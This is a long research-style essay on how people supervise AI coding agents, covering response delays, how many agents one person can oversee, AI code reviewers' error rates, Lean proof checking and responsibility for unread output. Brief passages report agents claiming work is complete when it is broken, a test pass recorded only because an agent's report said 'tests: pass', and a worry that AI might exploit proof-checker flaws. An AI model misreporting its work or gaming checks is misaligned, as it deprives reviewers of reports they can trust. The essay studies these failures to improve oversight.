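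In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, the IBM psychologist Miller (1968) set limits of 0.1 seconds for a key press to register and about two seconds for most replies in a conversation with a computer. Miller reasoned that people hold the details of a task in short-term memory while they wait, and forget more of them the longer they wait. As the delay grows, efficiency drops suddenly at certain points instead of falling steadily. Once people have turned to something else, further delay does little more harm to their thinking, so for some tasks a ten-second response may be no better than a five-minute one. Miller also expected people to tolerate a delay better after finishing a piece of work than in the middle of one, because they have less to remember.

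Miller called the figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on real work. Even the shortest limit, 100 milliseconds, is still in dispute. In a 2017 experiment with computer mice, the shortest delay that people noticed ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds. A sceptical review of the limits in Web Performance Calendar cites this range as evidence against a universal limit, while a reply published there accepts the range as close enough to 100 milliseconds.

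### Waits too long to watch and too short to leave

Agents often take minutes to respond, well beyond all three limits. Cognition, which makes the Devin agent and the Windsurf code editor, argues in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) that the worst waits are too long for people to keep concentrating and too short for them to do other work. It calls this range the "Semi-Async Valley of Death". The company aims to respond within five seconds, a target it describes as arbitrary, and estimates that the chance of breaking someone's concentration "geometrically increases 10% every second".

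Cognition's figure of 10% per second could mean that each second of waiting carries a 10% chance of losing focus, so the chance of having lost it would be 41% after five seconds (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% after 20. It could also mean that the chance starts at some unstated level and grows by a tenth each second, which would make it 1.6 times as high after five seconds. Either way, it is a rough company figure rather than an experimental result. Cognition published it while announcing a fast search model, so the company had a commercial reason to stress the harm of waiting.

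A worst length of wait is still plausible. Suppose an agent needs three minutes of a person's attention each time it stops, and the person loses five minutes finding their place again if they leave for other work. They lose less time by sitting through waits shorter than five minutes and leaving during longer ones. The last column gives the lost time as a share of the wait plus the three minutes of attention.

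| Length of wait | Better choice | Time lost | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | stay | 10 seconds | 5% |
| 1 minute | stay | 1 minute | 25% |
| 5 minutes | either | 5 minutes | 63% |
| 20 minutes | leave | 5 minutes | 22% |
| 1 hour | leave | 5 minutes | 8% |

The worst wait lasts as long as it takes to refocus, which depends on the work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers interrupted while fixing a bug took 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those interrupted during architecture or security work took 30 to 60 minutes. If those figures apply to waiting for agents, the worst wait for difficult work is much longer than a few seconds. The paper also cites evidence that interrupting oneself can be more disruptive than an outside interruption.

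People rarely know how long a wait will last. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. One said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent for mistakes, and one caught it looking in the wrong folder, but most found its log hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven used their phones or social media. Some stayed away longer than they had intended.

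Suppose in the example above, a wait is equally likely to last one minute or 30. Someone who always stays loses 15.5 minutes on average, and someone who always leaves loses five. Someone who knew the length in advance could stay for the short waits and leave for the long ones, and would lose only three. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), which describes an agent that repairs failing tests, reports that several developers at Google wanted an estimate of the remaining time so they could decide whether to wait or fix the code themselves.

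Pu and colleagues tried giving people something useful to do during the wait. Their tool, Sidecar, is a second chat beside the agent's. It lists decisions the agent has made and answers questions about the work, but it can't change anything. Sixteen people built a web application and generated a video with and without it. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished output. That could make the later review easier, because the reviewer already knows which choices to question. But participants also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing.

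### Whether slower answers improve judgment

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people behave differently when they wait longer for an answer. In the study, 240 people each did three writing tasks or three advice tasks with GPT-4o, and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. If ten seconds were a firm limit on attention, those who waited 20 seconds should have behaved differently from those who waited two.

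The delay made no significant difference to how many prompts people sent, how often they copied and pasted the answers, how much they trusted the answers, or the workload they reported. They sent more prompts for writing tasks (6.2 on average) than for advice tasks (5.1), whatever the delay.

But people rated the fastest answers lower. On a seven-point scale, answers that arrived after two seconds scored 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings were 6.19 after two seconds and 6.44 after nine, and the 20-second group didn't differ significantly from either. The same model wrote all the answers, so the delay probably changed people's impressions rather than the quality of the text. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

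This could mislead a reviewer, because a slow answer may look better considered than it is. But the effect was only about a third of a point, and there was no similar effect on trust. The experiment is also limited evidence about concentration during real work. Tan and colleagues recorded what people did in the chat, but didn't measure whether their minds wandered or grade the finished work. The participants had one simple task at a time and nothing important at stake, whereas a developer may have a deadline and three other agents running.

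Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Park and colleagues (2019) and Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which found that well-designed delays can help people tell a machine's good advice from bad and make them less likely to over-rely on it. Those experiments predate today's agents and involved separate decisions rather than long projects.

A pause is likely to help only if people use it to think. In the 2026 experiment, only five people, all in the nine-second group, described using the wait to plan their next question or reread the instructions. The people Pu and colleagues interviewed sometimes tried to plan ahead, but they couldn't write their ideas down without opening another window.

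When the AI is fast, designers can put a pause where it helps the reviewer. A program could ask reviewers what they expect before showing the agent's answer, which may reduce automation bias, or show a change for a minute before allowing approval. Tan and colleagues warn, however, that slowing an answer to make it seem more considered can deceive users, so a program should explain any deliberate delay.

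### How many agents one person can supervise

Many people fill the wait by starting another agent. Researchers worked out how far this can go when they studied people controlling several robots. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula that amounts to

agents per person = 1 + working time / attention time

Working time is how long an agent can make progress alone, and attention time is how long the person must then spend on it. If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise five agents, because there is time to deal with the other four while the first one works.

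If the agent becomes four times faster, it works for five minutes before it needs another five minutes of attention, so one person can supervise only two agents. That person's maximum output is still 12 tasks an hour, however fast the agents are, because each task takes five minutes of attention.

| Agents running | Tasks per hour if each takes 20 minutes of agent work | Tasks per hour if each takes 5 minutes of agent work |
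|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |

The faster model raises output 2.5-fold for someone who runs one agent, but not at all for someone who already runs five. That person can now get the same output from two agents, with each task finished in ten minutes instead of 25. Running ten agents only makes each of them wait longer.

In a 2004 experiment, Olsen and Wood (*Fan-out*) had groups of eight people compete for prizes by searching mazes with simulated robots. When one type of robot moved five times faster, the average number a person kept moving fell from 4.44 to 1.62. Their version of the formula leaves out the 1 because a robot can keep moving while it receives instructions.

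In the same experiment, the estimated attention that each robot needed also fell by 28%. Olsen and Wood suggest that people with fewer robots to look after spend less time monitoring and switching between them. If the same happened with agents, a task that took five minutes of attention would take 3.6, and the limit would rise from 12 tasks an hour to almost 17. Faster agents could therefore raise a busy person's output by reducing the number of tasks they have to keep in mind.

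When a simpler robot that stopped at every obstacle moved three times faster, people couldn't keep even one running continuously, and the estimated attention it needed rose by 20%. An AI agent that works quickly but often gets stuck could have a similar effect.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual formulas tend to overestimate how many robots a person can handle, because the number depends on how long the person thinks a robot can work alone as well as how long it actually can. Suppose someone checks an agent after ten minutes although it could have worked for 20. If each check takes five minutes, they can supervise three agents instead of five. Each task also takes two checks instead of one, so their output falls from 12 tasks an hour to six. More trust would raise output, but it is justified only if the agent is reliable.

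### The cost of switching between agents

The formula treats attention time as fixed, but people need time to remember what each agent was doing. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares switching between agents to a computer loading a new program each time it changes tasks, except that a person takes minutes and never recovers everything. He says he feels more productive than ever, but also more tired.

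If the reviewer needs two minutes to recall each task, each one takes seven minutes of attention instead of five. One person can then supervise just under four of the slower agents and complete at most 8.6 tasks an hour instead of 12. Osmani recommends running only as many agents as one can properly review, which he puts in the low single digits for most people. He also recommends reviewing several results in one sitting. If the reviewer needs only one two-minute reminder for four related results, attention falls to 5.5 minutes per task and the limit rises to 10.9 tasks an hour. The saving would be smaller for unrelated changes, because the reviewer would have to recall a different problem each time.

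Osmani is describing his own experience, but other developers report similar strain. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once for *ParallelPilot*. Three agents was the most common number, and people typically started another because they didn't want to wait for the first. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took extra effort. One participant couldn't remember what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it. Another found that when two agents did overlapping work, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after the other.

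Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and summarises what each has done. They tested it on 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Before the test, 14 of the 16 said that switching between agents was mentally taxing, and 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest. Fourteen finished all six tasks within 20 minutes using the dashboard, compared with eight without it.

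Those gains suggest that supervisors spend much of their time keeping track of agents rather than judging their work. They don't show that people can check more output, because the experiment didn't require anyone to review code or merge changes. Participants also didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents or better able to redirect them.

Not everyone finds agents tiring. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. But 41% said agents often reported that work was complete when parts were missing or broken. Both can be true because an agent can save more effort in writing code than it adds in supervision. The survey asked about agents in general, whereas Long and colleagues asked about running several at once.

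### Waiting in METR's trials

METR measured how much working time goes on waiting as part of a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

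In screen recordings of 44 of the tasks done with AI, the developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. If the 4% held across the whole trial, instant answers would still have left them about 14% slower than without AI, rather than 19% (1.19 × 0.96 = 1.14). The 4% doesn't include any time they needed to refocus after waiting. One developer went on Twitter during waits, and another never waited for more than about 20 seconds.

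The tools in that trial are now old. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both results were also consistent with a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI, so the follow-up probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

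Waiting had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the agent's task had taken. If an agent works for 30 minutes and the developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking it, the task takes 40 minutes from start to finish but only ten minutes of the developer's time. The developer's time determines how much one person can supervise, and the total time determines how soon anyone can use the result.

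In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. These estimates could be far too high, since the developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

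### When speed helps a reviewer and when it hurries them

Fast responses are most useful in the middle of a review, when the reviewer may want to ask why a function changed or have an agent run a test on a suspicious line. If the reviewer makes ten such requests, two-second responses add 20 seconds to the review, while one-minute responses add ten minutes and ten chances to get distracted. Miller predicted that people would leave many questions unasked if the computer couldn't answer at the speed of conversation.

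Tan and colleagues' results count somewhat against that prediction, since people sent as many prompts with a 20-second delay as with a two-second one. However, 12 participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, said they had changed how they wrote prompts. Some put more into each prompt to avoid another wait. Longer waits or a busier working day might discourage questions more.

Faster output stops helping once text appears faster than people can read it. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. In *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how programs display AI-written code, one participant described "trying to keep up" with fast output without really processing it. Others ignored the speed and read the code once it was complete. A program can avoid the problem by showing the finished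 result and letting reviewers read at their own pace.

Faster agents are most likely to rush people who try to keep every agent busy. If the five agents in the earlier example become four times faster and the person keeps them all working, the person can give each task only 1.25 minutes of attention (1 + 5/1.25 = 5). The person would complete 48 tasks an hour instead of 12, but each task would get a quarter of the attention it got before. So many requests in quick succession could also cause approval fatigue.

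## How much of the checking machines can take over

Someone who supervises several fast agents has little time to check each result, so it matters how much of the work machines can check. If a machine could fully check some kind of work, people who want humans out of the workflow and people who see review as the slowest step would have little to disagree about in that case.

A machine can run tests, have an AI model read the work, or check a formal proof. A pass means something different in each case:

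| Method | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | A model looked for problems and reported none | Anything the model overlooked or misjudged |
| Tests | The program gave the expected results in the cases tried | Cases nobody tried, and expectations that were wrong |
| Formal proof | The program has the specified properties for every input | Requirements missing from the specification |

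AI reviewers can comment on anything, including whether a change is clumsy or unnecessary, but they give the weakest guarantee. Proofs give the strongest guarantee, but only for properties that someone has stated mathematically.

Tests can cover only a tiny part of the inputs a program might receive. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to try them all. Hiding the tests from the agents, as StrongDM does with its scenarios, makes the tests harder to cheat but doesn't add the missing cases. A proof covers every case. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a compression library, and proved the new code correct "for every possible input".

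A proof that software has a certain property is useful only if that property captures what people need from the software. For example, an obvious requirement for compression software is that unpacking a compressed file restores the original. A program that copies the file without compressing it also meets that requirement.

### How an AI reviewer reads a change

AI review is already routine. About four in five of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study use it, and Osmani cites a GitHub figure of more than 60 million reviews by Copilot, a tenfold increase in a year or less.

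Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what such reviewers do. They collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later found and fixed. The AI reviewer gets the title, the description, the proposed change and a copy of the project as it stood at the time. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It usually works like this:

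1. It looks at the change and the project's history.
2. It reads and searches related files, which takes up about 75% of its steps.
3. It sometimes runs code to test a suspicion, in about 8% of its steps.
4. It writes a list of problems, with the most serious first.

Running code can reveal bugs that reading doesn't. While working on a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the program on them. It found that the program could identify the video on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested, a bug that other models missed.

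Across the six strongest models, the reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%, so looking in the wrong place was rarely why they failed.

### How many faults they find, and how many they imagine

A reviewer's *recall*, called c in the formula for escaped errors, is the share of real faults it reports. Its *precision* is the share of its reports that are right, and the rest are false alarms.

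Figures from 2026 benchmarks differ widely, partly because the benchmarks define a real fault differently. Yang and colleagues use bugs that people confirmed and fixed. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes bugs from SWE-bench and traces each one to the pull request that introduced it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses problems that human reviewers raised. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) counts a comment as right if the developer then acted on it, which made it possible to score more than 500,000 pull requests. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) and *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compare the AI's comments with reference lists. A dash marks a figure with no close equivalent in that benchmark.

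| Benchmark | Share of faults found | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 72% (best model) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 46–50% (five highest tools) | 66–76% (five highest tools) |
| *From Static to Dynamic* | 34–63% | 46–63% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | about 40% | – |
| Pereira and colleagues | about 33% (best systems) | – |
| *OpenCodeReview* | 12–29% | 7–38% |

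Some of the spread comes from the age of the models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best score was 47.7% among models released in February 2026 and 71.9% among those released in July. Pereira and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-5.2. A review by Claude Opus 5, the July model, took about ten minutes and cost $2.97, far less than an hour of a programmer's time.

Reference lists can also make false alarms look too common, because a correct comment that isn't on the list counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a list of 136 issues that experts had found in 50 pull requests. In 41 cases, at least three tools raised the same concern and it wasn't on the list. In a more direct test, experts read 150 comments without knowing what the developers had done about them. They judged 60.7% to be real issues, so about four in ten were false alarms. Most of the researchers work for the company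 that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the code improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an automated reviewer flags 70 of those and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Then 61% of its flags are right. If only ten changes are faulty and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, it flags seven of them and about 50 sound ones. Only 12% of its flags are then right, and people would soon stop reading them.

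A tool can make useful comments and still miss most faults. Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. Suppose one change in ten is faulty and a tool raises no false alarms. If it catches 72% of faulty changes, the chance that a change it passes is faulty falls from 10% to 3%. If it catches 8.1%, the chance falls only to 9.3%, so the team learns almost nothing from a clean report.

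AI reviewers also do worse on some kinds of code than their average scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that a combined score for precision and recall was nearly 28 percentage points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of up to 50 lines, mostly because the tools missed more issues. Agents tend to write long changes, so this drop affects the work that most needs checking. Yang and colleagues saw scores fall by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in the change itself and more required knowledge of the project.

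### When checkers miss the same errors

A team might hope to make up for one checker's weaknesses by adding another. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second checker misses half of what the first one missed, 10% get through. For 1,000 errors:

| | Unrelated misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first checker | 200 | 200 |
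| Missed by the second checker | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by both | 40 | 100 |

The second checker misses 20% in both columns, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The team has to run both checkers on the same known errors and count how many both miss.

Yang and colleagues' data show that AI is more likely to miss the bugs that people miss. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. If its misses were unrelated to people's, the two figures would be about the same. Human reviewers caught half the bugs in the benchmark, so people and the AI together found 82.1%. With unrelated misses they would have found about 86%, so most of the benefit of using both remained despite the overlap.

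AI models seem to overlap much more with each other in which bugs they miss. Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic each found between 46% and 49% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. If the models' misses were unrelated, together they would have found 86%. When an agent merged the three models' reviews, the resulting list contained 52.8% of the bugs. Merging three reviews by a single model did just as well, at 53.6%. Some of the shortfall may be because the merging agent dropped correct findings.

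Some faults are evidently hard for every tool. Zhang and colleagues' list of 136 issues included six that none of 20 tools found. A typical commercial tool missed about 53% of the list, so if the misses were unrelated, an issue would have about a one in 300,000 chance of being missed by all 20.

One reason AI reviewers make the same mistake is that they all read the same misleading text. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but every model Yang and colleagues tested approved it.

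Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, suggests having different models review code and treating their reviews as advice rather than a final verdict. The merged reviews suggest that changing the model helps less than changing the evidence the reviewer works from. Reviewers that don't see the author's explanation, like those that checked the Bun rewrite, can't be misled by it. Running the program produces evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's description.

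In the survey that Kerner cites, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. In Zhang and colleagues' data, more than half of the merged pull requests that a tool had reviewed show no human activity after the review, though someone may have read the tool's comments without replying.

Having a person read the AI's review as well doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to the problems the AI had listed. The developers found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

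### What Lean checks

Mathematics is the best test of how far machine checking can go, because a theorem either follows from its assumptions or doesn't. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and a *proof assistant*, a tool for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Mathematicians have also built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems checked in Lean.

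A Lean user states a theorem in Lean's language and then gives a proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If a step is missing or has the wrong sign, the check fails. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that people need to trust only the kernel, so the proof can come from anyone, including an AI that makes frequent mistakes.

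Retries give wrong code more chances to pass a set of tests, but an agent can try a million faulty proofs without making the proof checker Lean more likely to accept one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction that the error invalidated.

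Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. Nobody had run Lean on those proofs, so it didn't miss the sign error. But the episode isn't strong evidence that Lean code makes a manuscript safer, because there was only one original error, and if it had landed in a manuscript at random, it would have had a 55% chance of hitting one without Lean code. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is the way Lean works.

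A manuscript can also come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" still has to find out which statement Lean checked.

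### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so people would discover the mistake.

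Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean accidentally added the assumption that a and b are equal, the statement would still be true but far easier to prove. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and only a person or another checker who compared the statement with the real theorem would notice the problem.

An expert can check a two-line statement in a moment, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library of more than 250,000. At 500 lines an hour, a person could read those definitions in about 11 hours, compared with more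 than 500 for the whole library, though dense definitions probably take longer to read than ordinary code.

Xena's writer hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list, which would make the theorem false. Few business programs have this check, because a wrong refund rule can be consistent with the rest of the program.

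### Whether the result matters

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians with long experience of proof assistants argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. In their example, a group was formalising a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions when an AI company produced its own formal proof first. The group tried to tidy up the AI's code but found it less trouble to throw it away and do the work properly, still with help from AI.

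Avigad and colleagues take a similar view of Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true, so checking it again added little, and the code itself probably has little lasting value. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, was different because checking it in Lean settled an open question. Avigad and colleagues say there seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct, even though most of the written proof is incomprehensible.

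Code that passes every check can still be impossible for the next person to work with. Machine checking therefore does little to keep people informed, which is one purpose of review. Avigad and colleagues consider understanding the main reason to do mathematics, but a company that only needs a correct program may not mind if its people don't understand the code.

### Checking the checker

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. Lean recently had a *soundness bug*, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Xena notes the worry that an AI rewarded for passing the check might look for such flaws. As one safeguard, Lean lets users export a proof and run it through an independently written checker. A false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in both programs.

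Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent the writer a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof then compiled in Lean. The writer ran the code in isolation because unfamiliar code could delete files.

Ordinary software tests need similar care. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends asking whether the check ran properly on the version someone is about to approve, and separately whether it can tell acceptable work from unacceptable. In the Bun rewrite, Sumner addressed the first question by manually confirming that the tests were running. These audits take time, but a team can do them once per checker rather than once per change.

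### Why most work has no such checker

Most requirements are never written down. A team that finds a duplicate function, as Effect's maintainer did, can write a rule against duplicates, but it would also have to think of every other rule it needs.

Some qualities of AI output also depend on judgment. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers classify 60 of an AI's review comments. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 means they always agreed. Zhang and colleagues point out that a comment's usefulness depends partly on the project's priorities and on what the developer already knew. An AI can learn to predict such judgments, but they aren't facts that can be proved.

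In other work, people find out only later whether a result was right. This is the delay in Catalini and colleagues' model of verification costs. A bank learns whether a loan was sound when the borrower repays it or stops paying, and a company may learn what a contract clause means only when a court interprets it. A machine can still check parts of such work, such as whether the loan file is complete and the interest calculation is right.

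### Whether the bottleneck disappears or moves

Machines can take over much of the checking in mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that the proof assistant Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", which exists because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Avigad and colleagues hope that AIs will one day check their own reasoning against Lean as they work and discard mistakes before anyone sees them. People already have almost no proof checking left to do for theorems that the existing definitions in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, can express.

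On the other view, people will spend the time they save on writing specifications and auditing checkers. Suppose a referee needs 100 hours to check a long proof but only two to check its statement. If Lean checks the proof, the referee can handle 50 times as many results. If each result also requires 11 hours of reading new definitions, the gain falls to less than eightfold (100/13). If AI then produces 20 times as many results, the backlog returns, and most of the work is reading definitions.

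How far the bottleneck moves therefore depends on how often people can reuse a specification. Mathematicians check a definition once and use it in thousands of theorems. In April 2026, according to de Moura, Signal and two other organisations announced a project to verify Signal's messaging protocol and its code in Lean. More than 100 million people rely on the protocol, so months spent on the specification could be worthwhile. A company that changes its checkout page every week would have to keep revising the specification, and might spend more time on that than on reading the changes.

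For everyday code, teams will mostly have to rely on tests and AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports skipping human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. The range of changes that can skip it could grow quickly if AI reviewers keep improving as they did in the first half of 2026, but the scores on private code suggest that this will happen later at many companies than in open-source projects.

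## Who is responsible for output that nobody read

Even where machines do most of the checking, some errors get through, and the people harmed will want someone to answer for them. A reliable enough model can replace human review if the only purpose of review is to catch errors. But Ronacher argues that review also exists to make someone answerable, and if so, reliability alone doesn't determine whether a model can replace it.

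Being responsible can mean having to pay for the damage or having known enough to prevent it. A company can owe compensation for work that none of its staff understood, so people who disagree about responsibility are sometimes using the word in different senses.

### How approval separates from understanding

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar hold a person responsible for a decision only if they have both authority and capacity. *Authority* is the formal right to make the decision. *Capacity* is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does, why, and how it could go wrong. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, such as making a payment or releasing software.

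Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day, a proper review takes 30 minutes, and nobody could understand a typical change in less than 15. The reviewer can check ten changes a day properly. If 40 arrive, each gets seven and a half minutes, so the reviewer still has the authority to approve them but not enough time to understand any of them. The company requires a signature on every change, so the reviewer looks for a quicker reason to sign, such as a green tick from the automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar call these *proxy signals*.

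Some argue that adding more automated tests speeds up the decline of careful code review. The tick beside a passing test takes less time to read than code, so a busy reviewer who gets more ticks reads less code. Eventually the team comes to expect reviews like this, and its reviewers become less able to read code closely.

The responsibility vacuum becomes visible when something breaks. In one example, a reviewer approved a change because the test system showed a pass. The system had recorded that pass because the agent's report contained the words "tests: pass". The program that managed the agent had confirmed only that the agent said its work was complete. Every part worked as designed, but nobody who could approve the change understood it. A team can fix this fault by running the tests itself instead of trusting the agent's report, but Romanchuk and Bondar argue that even a genuine pass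 wouldn't give the reviewer any understanding of the change.

They offer no measurements and say the argument needs none, because any fixed number of reviewers can be given too much work, which is hard to dispute. They also claim that understanding collapses all at once beyond a threshold, but this holds only if reviewers divide their time evenly. The reviewer with 40 changes could read ten properly and sign the other 30 unread, much as reviewers seem to have done at the company He and colleagues studied. Someone would then understand a quarter of the changes, and the team could make sure these were the most important ones.

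### Managers already answer for work they haven't read

A head of engineering may be responsible for thousands of changes a year without reading any of them, and few people think this makes the job a sham.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument leaves room for this. One of its stated conditions is that nobody owns the work as a whole and each decision needs its own approval. They see three ways out for an organisation with too much to review:

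- slow the agents until people can keep up
- make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, including the errors that will get through
- let the system act on its own authority and treat the results as the organisation's liability

The second option is roughly what managers do. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a similar proposal by Green, in which an institution would have to justify an AI system, evaluate it, and get democratic approval for it, instead of relying on individuals to oversee its decisions.

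But the comparison with managers is imperfect, because an employee who writes a faulty program probably understood it, even if the manager didn't. The employee also had a reason to be careful, and the manager can ask them what went wrong. If an agent wrote the program and a reviewer skimmed it, the manager can't ask anyone who understood it at the time. People can still study the code afterwards, perhaps with an agent's help, and that may be enough to repair the fault and compensate the customer, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

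It is fair to hold managers responsible for results only if they control how the work is done. Someone who chooses the agents, sets their limits and can stop them has that control, but a junior reviewer who must approve 40 changes a day doesn't. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in the reviewer's position, who take the blame without having had real control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

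### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A coding agent working on an online shop would not normally count as high-risk.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

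- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

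The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

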